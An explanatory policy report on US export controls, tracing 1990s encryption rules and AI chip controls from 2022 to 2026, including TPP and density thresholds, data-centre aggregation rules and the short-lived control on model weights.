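BIS still controls some connecting equipment for a few destinations. For example, it applies a zero de minimis level to some foreign-made computers that contain American high-speed interconnect devices and are going to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria.

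### Encryption with an empty socket

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. One measure of its strength is key length in bits, since each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In the early 1990s US law treated strong encryption software as a munition under the ITAR. From 1992 companies could fairly easily export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, and many sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the EAR at the end of 1996, but strong products still generally needed a licence.

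Officials argued that American intelligence agencies needed to be able to read foreign communications and that police needed to read criminals' messages. They offered to ease export controls for companies that developed "key recovery", a system that would let the authorities obtain a user's key.

A company could try to avoid the problem by leaving encryption out of its product and providing a place for customers to add it. A mail program might have an "encrypt" button that passes each message to whatever encryption module the customer has installed. If the module came from a company in another country, the American seller would never have exported any encryption.

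The government therefore controlled interfaces for adding encryption as well as the encryption itself. The EAR call this kind of interface an "open cryptographic interface", meaning a mechanism designed to let a customer or another party insert cryptographic functions without help from the manufacturer or its agents. An interface does not count as open if it offers only a fixed set of encryption methods and key lengths. General-purpose interfaces, which let a program call any kind of add-on, also fall outside the definition if they contain no encryption functions themselves. The makers of an early American web server reportedly removed code that only called an outside encryption program, after officials told them that the code itself made the server subject to control.

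This was stricter than the approach to computers. Officials did not restrict ordinary network cards, although clusters depended on them, but they treated a program containing no encryption as an encryption product because customers could attach encryption to it.

Software companies responded by requiring their own approval for encryption modules added after the sale. Microsoft's encryption interface for Windows, introduced in the mid-1990s, accepted only modules that Microsoft had signed. Developers submitted their modules to Microsoft, which added a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Windows checked the signature before loading a module and rejected any that was unsigned or altered. Because nobody could insert a module without Microsoft's help, the interface did not count as open in the legal sense. Sun Microsystems later required similar signatures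 for encryption modules in Java.

Signing gave the government a control point inside software that had already left the country. But it covered only modules that used that one interface. Users abroad could run a separate encryption program before handing their data to the American product, or install foreign software that sat between the product and the network. Programmers in Australia wrote a free library of encryption functions that developers around the world used, and programmers in Europe distributed an encryption add-on for the popular Apache web server. The signature check also ran on users' own computers, and in 1999 a researcher showed that users could bypass it in Windows.

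### The reform of January 2000

Critics said that the policy made American products worse without keeping strong encryption from anyone. A George Washington University survey in June 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. American companies had to maintain two versions of their products and explain to foreign banks why they were getting the weaker one. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks.

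The weak export version was also becoming useless, partly because of clustering. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Anyone with access to a university's computers, as well as American intelligence, could therefore break the encryption that foreign customers relied on.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to non-government buyers after a one-time technical review, except in countries the United States considered state sponsors of terrorism. Companies could export retail products to foreign governments as well. The department also relaxed its rules on published encryption code.

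The deciding factor was that strong encryption was available abroad. If it had not been, the signature requirement would probably have held reasonably well, because users would have had little to insert. If combining products had been difficult, foreign customers could still have bought a complete foreign product. The ease of adding a foreign module only made the controls look futile sooner. The commercial cost of the controls also helps explain the timing, since American companies wanted to sell software for online shopping and banking just as that market was growing quickly.

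Since the reform, the Commerce Control List has still covered many products that use encryption keys longer than 56 bits, but a licence exception lets companies export most of them. BIS must classify the more sensitive products before the exception applies, while companies can classify many ordinary ones themselves. An older edition of the BIS rules on de minimis content also referred to a registration that companies had to file for ordinary products, but the current edition does not. Products with an open cryptographic interface still need BIS's review before export.

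## AI chips since 2022: rules against adding up smaller pieces

In the 1990s the United States could have stopped clusters of ordinary computers only by controlling the processors inside them, and the commercial cost was too high. Controlling processors is more practical for AI because developers of large models depend on a few specialised chips. Most of these come from the American company Nvidia, and TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones. BIS began controlling these chips by performance in October 2022. Buyers and sellers then found ways to get similar computing power from chips below the limits, from separate parts or from rented machines, and BIS changed what it measured each time.

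### October 2022: speed and connections

The October 2022 rule created entry 3A090 for chips that both had a processing figure of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS calculated the processing figure by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits.

BIS included connection speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Slow links leave a fast chip idle part of the time, much as networks slowed clusters in the 1990s.

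Nvidia's A100 chip met both tests, with a processing figure of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but links of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made the same change to its newer H100 and sold that version as the H800. Both versions were legal because the entry covered only chips that met both tests.

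Good engineers could reduce the handicap of slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its programmers reorganised the work so that the chips needed to exchange less data, and set aside some of each chip's processing units to manage the data transfers.

The October 2022 package also controlled complete systems by requiring a licence for items going into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that reaches 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet, or roughly 1,200 cubic metres. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) About 3,000 H100s would reach the 32-bit figure. This aggregation rule added up the performance of many chips, but only within that volume, so an operator could stay outside the definition by spreading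 the same chips through a larger hall and connecting them with longer cables.

### October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

BIS replaced these tests for chips in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the connection speed, so the A800 and H800 came under control, and it defined two measures:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

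Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. If a chip can work with several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP. The exporter also adds up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip. The applicable die area includes only logic dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors.

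BIS explained that it added density to stop buyers from getting round the limit by purchasing a larger number of smaller data-centre chips that would together match a restricted one. The resulting limits were these:

| TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Controlled under 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Controlled under 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Controlled under 3A090.b, with some lighter rules |
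| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Controlled under 3A090.b, with some lighter rules |
| Below 1,600 | Any | Outside both paragraphs |

The limits below 4,800 apply only to chips that companies design or market for data centres, so most gaming chips escape them.

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China. Its die is the same size as that of Nvidia's earlier H100 but has much less processing power.

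| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-and-add steps per second, 16-bit | 494.75 trillion | 74 trillion |
| TPP | 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832 | 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Result | Controlled under 3A090.a | Outside both paragraphs |

The H20 fell just below two limits, 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density. The density limit made the chip expensive to produce, because a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750 square millimetres of silicon to stay below 3.2. That is close to the largest die a standard lithography machine can print. Nvidia therefore had to use nearly as much silicon for an H20 as for an H100, which could do almost seven times the work.

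If a designer cuts an H100 into equal small chips, the density stays at 19.4 however many pieces there are. Nine pieces have a TPP of 1,759 each and remain controlled. Ten pieces have a TPP of 1,583 each, which is below 1,600, so all ten are uncontrolled. The density test therefore prevents a designer from avoiding the controls by splitting a powerful chip into a few parts, but it doesn't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. A buyer can still avoid the controls by accepting ten times as many chips, with ten times as many packages and connections.

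The test also did not limit how many H20s a customer could buy. Analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024, with the same total TPP as about 150,000 H100s. TPP understates the H20's usefulness for running models, as opposed to training them, because running a large model often depends on how fast the chip can read its memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's.

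In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia, the letter also covered other chips with the same memory or connection speeds, and officials cited the risk that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS was again restricting chips by connection speed, 18 months after removing it from the published limits. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. That summer the administration agreed to license the chip, but Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it.

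### Controlled chips inside boards and servers

Few customers buy bare AI chips. Manufacturers mount them on boards and put the boards into servers, so an exporter might classify the server instead of the chip. Entry 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain a chip above the 3A090 limits.

That left servers that also encrypt data. Exporters generally classify these under the encryption entries, where many ordinary products face light controls. A server with eight H100s could therefore have been classified in the same entry as office equipment. In October 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to a series of entries, including 5A002 and 5A992 for encryption products. These paragraphs cover items that belong in those entries but also meet the performance limits of 3A090 or 4A090. An exporter who classifies a server under an encryption entry must therefore still check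 the chips inside it.

The .z paragraphs classify a product by the AI chip inside it, whatever the chip's share of the price. They work like the see-through rule here, but an exporter can find the answer in the control list without asking whether a part is the principal element. The advanced computing foreign direct product rule has a similar effect abroad. As the National Law Review (2026) explains, a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains subject to the EAR after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign board or server.

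### Memory as a component

An AI chip needs memory that can supply data as fast as it calculates. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. A Chinese company that designs its own processor still needs HBM, so in December 2024 BIS added the memory to its control list as 3A090.c. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the new rules as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI and of its own chip industry.

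BIS again used a density, controlling HBM stacks whose bandwidth divided by area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that delivers 800 gigabytes per second and measures 110 square millimetres has a density of 7.3. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit, so a buyer could not switch to a slightly slower one.

The entry does not cover HBM that a manufacturer has packaged with a processor, because the processor determines the classification. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that intermediaries were attaching HBM to cheap logic chips with weak solder, which allowed Chinese buyers to detach the memory afterwards. A rule based on whether the part can be removed, like the missile regime's, would have dealt with this more directly.

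### The dies made for Huawei and the foundry rule

At the next level down, a foundry receives a design file and makes wafers of identical dies. It may know little about the finished product, because another company may package the dies, attach memory and sell the result.

In October 2024 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC told the US government and halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Two million would be enough for a million of Huawei's later Ascend 910C processors, which use two dies each, before losses in packaging. That is five times the 200,000 advanced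 AI chips that the head of BIS said Huawei could make in 2025.

BIS responded in January 2025 with a presumption, set out in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It applies to logic chips made on a process of 16 nanometres or better, or with three-dimensional transistors. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for a data centre. The exporter has to overcome the presumption, and according to a later notice, BIS (2026), it could do so by relying on approved designers, authorized designers or approved packaging companies.

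BIS keeps a list of approved designers, while authorized designers meet published criteria, such as being headquartered in certain countries. For a chip from any other designer, the original rule let the foundry or an approved packaging company attest that the finished package contained fewer than 30 billion transistors, a limit that was due to rise in later years for packages without HBM. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying the process's transistor density by the area of the dies.

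Suppose a process puts 90 million transistors on each square millimetre. A die of 300 square millimetres then has 27 billion transistors, so a package with one die is below the limit. A package with two has 54 billion, and the presumption stands. Because BIS counts transistors across the whole package, a designer can't get below the limit by dividing a large processor between several dies in the same package.

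Transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP, because a large phone processor may have as many transistors as an AI chip and do far less AI work. But the foundry can work out the count from information it already has, whereas it would have to rely on the customer to report the TPP, and the Sophgo case shows that customers' claims may be unreliable. The count does not add up transistors across separate packages, and it does not reveal whether the same customer is behind two different orders. BIS relies on checks of the designer to find that out.

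### January 2026: licences for H200-class chips

In January 2026, BIS moved in the other direction by introducing case-by-case review for exports of some controlled chips to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's, and memory bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X also fits, though narrowly, with a TPP of 20,919.

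These chips remain on the control list, and their TPP is at least three times the 4,800 limit. BIS can refuse any application. The exporter must show that the US market has enough supply and that production for China will not take foundry capacity from American customers. The recipient must have adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Shipments of each product to China may not exceed half of what the company sells to US customers, counted in TPP.

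That last condition is a different kind of aggregation rule, which adds up a product's sales to all Chinese customers and compares the total with American sales. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, it could seek licences for up to 500,000 in China, and the ceiling would rise if American sales grew. The cap protects American buyers' relative position but sets no absolute limit on Chinese computing power.

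BIS said the change was needed to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Supporters of such sales argued that Chinese developers who use American chips stay dependent on them, and that the revenue pays for developing better chips. Opponents replied that chips are the resource Chinese developers lack most, and that an H200 gives them nearly seven times the TPP of an H20.

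### November 2026: adding up a data centre

Even a perfect control on shipments would not have stopped a Chinese company from renting time on a controlled chip in Malaysia. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as direct sales to China grew harder. It attributes much of this to data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies.

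Section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send covered chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the covered chips they can access. It takes at least 758 H100s or H200s to exceed the limit. Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 newer chips each, also exceed it.

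Only the part of a data centre that the restricted companies can use counts, whatever the centre's total size. A centre with 100,000 H100s and no such customers is outside the rule. BIS excluded HBM sold by itself, which provides no computing power. It allowed no licence exceptions. The section does not cover chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and WilmerHale calls the new threshold notably low by comparison. However, the old allowance applied to new shipments and renewed every year, while the new threshold applies to the computing power a customer has access to.

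Because TPP is a rate, BIS's threshold limits how quickly a customer can train a model more than how large the model can be. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, excluding earlier research and experiments. That is 57 days of continuous work for its 2,048 chips. A company with 757 chips of the same speed, just below the threshold, could in principle do the same work in about five months. The threshold therefore leaves considerable room for a customer willing to wait, although a developer that falls months behind on every model may find it hard to compete.

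### Three sites and one customer

The 12 million figure covers access at one data centre or across "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) summarises the definition as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data.

Suppose a cloud company has data centres in Norway, Sweden and Finland, and a company from Shenzhen rents 300 H100s in each.

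| Arrangement | TPP that counts | Licence needed under 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 H100s at each site, sites linked | 900 × 15,832 = 14.2 million | Yes |
| 300 at each site, sites not linked | 4.7 million at each | No |
| 252 at each site, sites linked | 756 × 15,832 = 11.97 million | No |

In the first arrangement, the customer gains nothing by dividing the chips between sites. In the second, three separate computer systems merely share an owner and a tenant. Whether they really are separate depends on their software and networks, and an operator that routinely balances its customers' work across all three sites will find it hard to claim that the systems are separate.

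The more difficult case is three unrelated cloud companies each renting 300 chips to the same Shenzhen company, at sites that share no resources. The tenant could still run different experiments at each site, or combine the results itself, and no provider would see more than its own 4.7 million TPP. The tenant resembles the refused aircraft buyer, with three cloud providers in place of three suppliers. The rule could cover this arrangement if the tenant's own connections made the sites operate as a unified whole, but each provider would also need to know about the others.

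Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points to a related gap in the rule, which does not make clear whether an operator must add up the access of separate restricted customers. If three unconnected Chinese companies each rent 300 chips in one building, the total is 14.2 million TPP, but each company has well under 12 million. A cautious operator would add them together. The firm advises companies to document whichever method they use.

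Distance still limits how well scattered chips work together. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are building networks to join data centres in different places, mainly because single sites run out of power and space. Signals take time to travel between distant sites, even over optical cables. For work that needs constant exchange of data, 900 chips in three countries are therefore less useful than 900 in one building, but the rule counts them equally once the sites are linked. In 2006 BIS took the opposite approach and told exporters not to add up processors across a standard network. Its new definition has no such exception and will cover more sites as operators connect them.

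### Changes of use after the sale

Export controls usually apply when something moves, but Section 744.24 also applies when chips stay where they are and the customer changes. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer, which needs a licence.

For example, a data centre operator in Portugal buys 2,000 H100s to serve a French bank. Two years later the bank leaves, and the operator offers a Chinese company access to 1,000 of the chips. The operator needs a licence before it provides that access, even though the chips have not moved. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds whether or not the operator took part in the original export. The supplier must tell the buyer at the time of sale that such a change would need permission.

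Data centres that were already giving restricted companies a significant volume of computing power before publication have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that applying by then is not enough. Operators that miss it could face "future export restrictions", which would hurt those that want to buy newer chips.

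BIS also says that an older rule, section 744.23, already covered some of these arrangements. Since October 2023 that section has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. Holland & Knight reports that BIS now reads the phrase to include a Chinese company that has remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power.

An operator has to check both a customer's share of capacity and its total TPP, because a customer can exceed one limit without exceeding the other. A Chinese company that rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre has 60% of the capacity but only 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold. One that rents 800 of 10,000 H100s has 12.7 million TPP but only 8% of the capacity.

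### Checking the customer's customers

A chip seller cannot see who logs in to a data centre, so BIS expects it to collect information about how the centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another restricted place directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. An unanswered question can therefore be enough to stop a sale that an ordinary catch-all control might allow because the seller knew of no restricted use.

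The check also extends to the customers of a data centre's tenants. BIS covers computing power that goes to an unrestricted customer that trains or helps to train models for a restricted company, or provides models to it. A Singaporean software firm that rents 800 H100s could bring the data centre's operator under the rule by using them to train a model for a client in Beijing. The operator may see only encrypted traffic and a Singaporean bank account, and the tenant may regard the client's name as confidential. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to renegotiate contracts to get this information.

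BIS added a simpler control for chips that smugglers might physically divert. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips will be used for. Shipments to recipients with a headquarters or parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports them every month.

### The exemption for recommender systems

No licence is needed if the data centre provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The term covers tools that a company designed and uses exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. This includes software that suggests shoes in an online shop or chooses the next clip in a video app, but not software that writes product descriptions or generates clips.

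BIS reasons that recommenders do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. The exemption spares large Chinese internet companies, whose shops and apps need many chips to run recommenders, and the data centres that serve them.

The word "exclusively" is difficult to enforce because a recommender runs on the same H100 as a language model, so the owner of an exempt cluster could use it for training overnight. The supplier could learn of this only from the customer or from patterns in the cluster's activity. The definition sets no limit on exempt computing power, so a customer could hide far more than 12 million TPP with a false report. Investigators would at least have the report as evidence of what the customer had claimed.

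### Fewer options for foundries

The November rule also removes some of the options that BIS left foundries in January 2025. If a chip's designer or the designer's parent company is in a country of concern or one of the five newly controlled countries, the foundry or packaging company can no longer overcome the presumption by attesting to the chip's characteristics. Instead, the designer generally has to be approved or authorized.

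A Malaysian company that designs a 20-billion-transistor processor for cameras now needs approval from BIS, because Malaysian companies cannot qualify as authorized designers. Under the 2025 rule, an approved packaging company could have attested to the transistor count and shipped the chip. For countries like Malaysia, BIS now gives more weight to who designed the chip than to what the package contains. This makes it harder for a company to conceal its role by using another company, as Huawei allegedly did with Sophgo, but it also delays designers whose products have nothing to do with AI.

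### Objections and BIS's reasons

American chip companies objected to the controls from the start. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued in October 2023 that broad controls imposed by the United States alone would send foreign customers to other suppliers without improving security. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia did lose sales, but its market share is a poor measure of China's total computing power, because a customer who replaces an H100 with a weaker Chinese chip lowers Nvidia's share and still has a worse chip.

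The November 2026 rule has also drawn a legal objection. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, recounts that BIS gave its old advice on selling computing capacity in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access, and that Congress has not passed it. If BIS needed the bill, it may lack the authority for at least part of the rule.

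BIS can answer that it still licenses the movement or transfer of chips, with the customer's use as a condition. That argument works well for a new shipment to a data centre, but less well for chips that have not moved in two years, where the "transfer" is a new rental contract.

Companies are also unhappy with the claim that some rentals were illegal all along. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements about past arrangements as contestable, and BIS has invited violators to disclose their violations voluntarily. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice now has to choose between reporting itself and defending its old reading. The rule's origin may encourage challenges, since BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

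BIS justifies the rule by what the computing power could be used for, naming the development of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disruption, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. It also argues that the rule extends existing limits on direct sales, which is a reasonable appeal to consistency. That argument is harder to reconcile with the January 2026 change, under which the same company may be able to buy H200s with a licence, although BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case.

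### Chinese clusters and what they cost

None of these rules can stop a company in China from linking Chinese chips in China. Huawei did this in April 2025 with CloudMatrix 384, a system that connects 384 of its Ascend 910C processors through nearly 7,000 optical transceivers. SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 rack:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors | 384 | 72 |
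| 16-bit performance | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power per petaflop | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW |

Huawei therefore built a faster system from processors that were each about a third as fast, though it uses 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. These are peak figures from a single analysis, and real programs may run less efficiently on Huawei's system.

Huawei's higher energy use matters less than it first appears. To match the Nvidia rack's 180 petaflops, Huawei's system would use about 335 kW, 190 kW more than the rack does. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost about $133,000 a year, which is small next to the roughly $3 million price of a rack. China has also been adding generating capacity quickly.

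The scarce inputs are dies and memory. Huawei needs 768 logic dies for one CloudMatrix, and every weaker processor also needs its own HBM. Combining many weak pieces worked in the 1990s because ordinary workstations were plentiful, but a cluster of Ascends uses up the parts that BIS controls. In September 2025 Huawei announced an 8,192-processor system for late 2026, which it said would use memory of its own design. If Huawei can make that memory in volume, clustering will become a much better substitute, limited mainly by how many dies SMIC can produce.

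### Smuggling and the effect on Chinese AI

Smuggling is harder to measure. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the think tank CNAS that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If the median is right and most of the chips were H100s, they had about as much total TPP as the million H20s that Nvidia sold legally.

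Court cases confirm that chips are smuggled, but not how many. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 4% of the CNAS median for a single year. Smugglers lie about the destination, so they do not need to split their orders to stay below a threshold. Rules about density and transistor counts do nothing to stop them, which is the argument for requiring licences for exports to countries where diversion is common.

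The effect on Chinese AI looks much larger in computers than in models. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the performance in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The dataset covers only part of the world's total, and Chinese operators have reasons not to disclose their supercomputers. Epoch also estimated that Chinese models had been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023.

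Both findings are compatible with the controls partly working. A developer with fewer chips can train a strong model by using them more efficiently, as DeepSeek did, and still be unable to run as many experiments or serve as many customers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. This is useful evidence because he had no reason to flatter American policy, though it comes from only one company.

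It is also hard to tell how much of this progress depended on gaps in the controls. V3 was trained on H800s that Nvidia sold under the 2022 rule, and Chinese internet companies reportedly ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips in 2023 before the rules tightened. Other companies rented chips abroad. A model released in 2025 may therefore reflect the chips its developer could obtain two years earlier, so the effect of a rule appears late, usually after BIS has issued another.

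## Controls on AI model weights and on models trained from other models

Limits on chips matter less to a company that can obtain a model someone else has already trained. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and often months of work, but anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without repeating that work. The United States has put weights on its control list only once, in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security created entry 4E091 in the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026.

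### What entry 4E091 covered

The E in 4E091 marks the technology group of the control list, so BIS classed weights with design drawings and manufacturing know-how. The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications).

BIS wanted to control capable models and used the amount of computation in training as a "reasonable proxy" for capability. Developers decide how much computation to use before training begins, and for a given design, more computation generally produces a better model. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models trained with less computation were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Government experts also expected models trained with 10²⁶ operations to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

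The rule shows how to count operations using a very simple model with N weights. Processing one piece of training data takes 2N operations, and working out how to correct the weights takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes 6 × N × D operations. If the same formula holds for a language model with 1 trillion weights, training it on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold, and training it on 17 trillion takes 1.02 × 10²⁶, just above it.

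The count included fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a task, but not data collection and selection. A developer could not stay below the threshold by stopping at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, calling the model finished and then adding 2 × 10²⁵ more through fine-tuning.

Exporting covered weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume approval for 18 countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and denial for the rest. A licence exception covered recipients headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 if they met security conditions, unless they were located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. An American developer could therefore store its weights in its own data centre in Brazil, but would probably not get a licence to send them to a Brazilian bank. The bank could still use the model over the internet, because the rule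 put no new limits on remote access to models.

BIS gave two main reasons for controlling the weights. Someone who holds them can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The weights are also easy to copy, so a single leak could be impossible to reverse.

### A threshold that could rise

The entry excluded published weights, which the EAR do not cover in any case. It also excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model when they could download a better one for free.

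This exclusion could raise the threshold without any new rule. If a published model appeared that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. Officials had to amend BIS's computer limits to raise them, whereas this threshold would have risen as open models improved. Somebody still had to judge which published model was best and how many operations it took to match it. Exporters could rely on official guidance for this or ask BIS for a ruling.

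### Weights as the product of a chip

Section 734.9(l), a foreign direct product rule written for weights, could cover a model trained abroad even if its only connection to the United States was the chips it was trained on. The rule treated a data centre as a factory and its AI chips as "major components" of that factory. If a developer outside the United States trained a 4E091 model on listed chips or servers that were subject to the EAR, the weights were also subject to the EAR, wherever they went.

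Suppose a Brazilian company had trained a closed model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia H100s in São Paulo and wanted to send the weights to a customer in Argentina. Under the rule, it would have needed an American licence, with a presumption of denial. Publishing the weights would have removed the licence requirement. Further training on other chips would not have removed it, and neither would quantization, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to make the file smaller.

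Under the rule, a Chinese developer that trained a closed model above the threshold on American chips would also have needed a US licence to send the weights abroad. BIS had little prospect of enforcing this, since it could not see the training or the transfer.

A cloud company that trains a model inside the United States for an American customer has exported nothing, but a customer with a foreign parent company could send the weights to its parent in minutes. BIS therefore added a red flag for customers whose parent companies were outside the 18 countries. The cloud company was supposed to ask these customers whether they intended to export the weights.

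### Why BIS dropped the entry

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the whole AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS would not enforce the rule in the meantime. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule burdened industry, strained relations with countries it treated as second-tier and "stifled American innovation".

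Most of the reported opposition concerned chips. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports objections from countries placed in lower tiers and from Nvidia and AMD, which argued that limits on chips could push buyers towards China. None of these objections was specific to weights, so the entry on weights seems to have been dropped largely because it was part of an unpopular package.

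The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for about 18 months after the announcement. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies making "risk-based decisions" about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to decide whether the announcement itself counted as a rule. The question became less important a year later, when BIS formally removed the entry and, as Holland & Knight notes, section 734.9(l).

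Critics of the weights control can point out that thieves do not apply for licences, and that developers already guard their best weights because a leak would ruin their business. BIS itself judged that developers held these weights closely. The control would also have claimed authority over foreign companies' models because of the chips those companies used. Defenders can reply that a licence gives the government influence over how companies protect lawful copies abroad, where those copies may be easier to steal. The burden would also have been small at first, since Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* reports that BIS did not believe any existing model met the entry's criteria.

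Closed American weights are still subject to the EAR after the removal of their own entry, because they are unpublished technology in the United States. Sending them to an embargoed country or a company on the Entity List can therefore still require a licence. BIS also warned in a May 2025 policy statement, summarised by Mondaq, that a foreign company could be added to the Entity List for training a model on behalf of a Chinese company, if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

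### What publication does

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, technology or software counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting it on an open website, placing it in a public library or presenting it at an open conference is enough. Published material is not subject to the EAR, with a few exceptions such as the firearm files and some encryption software.

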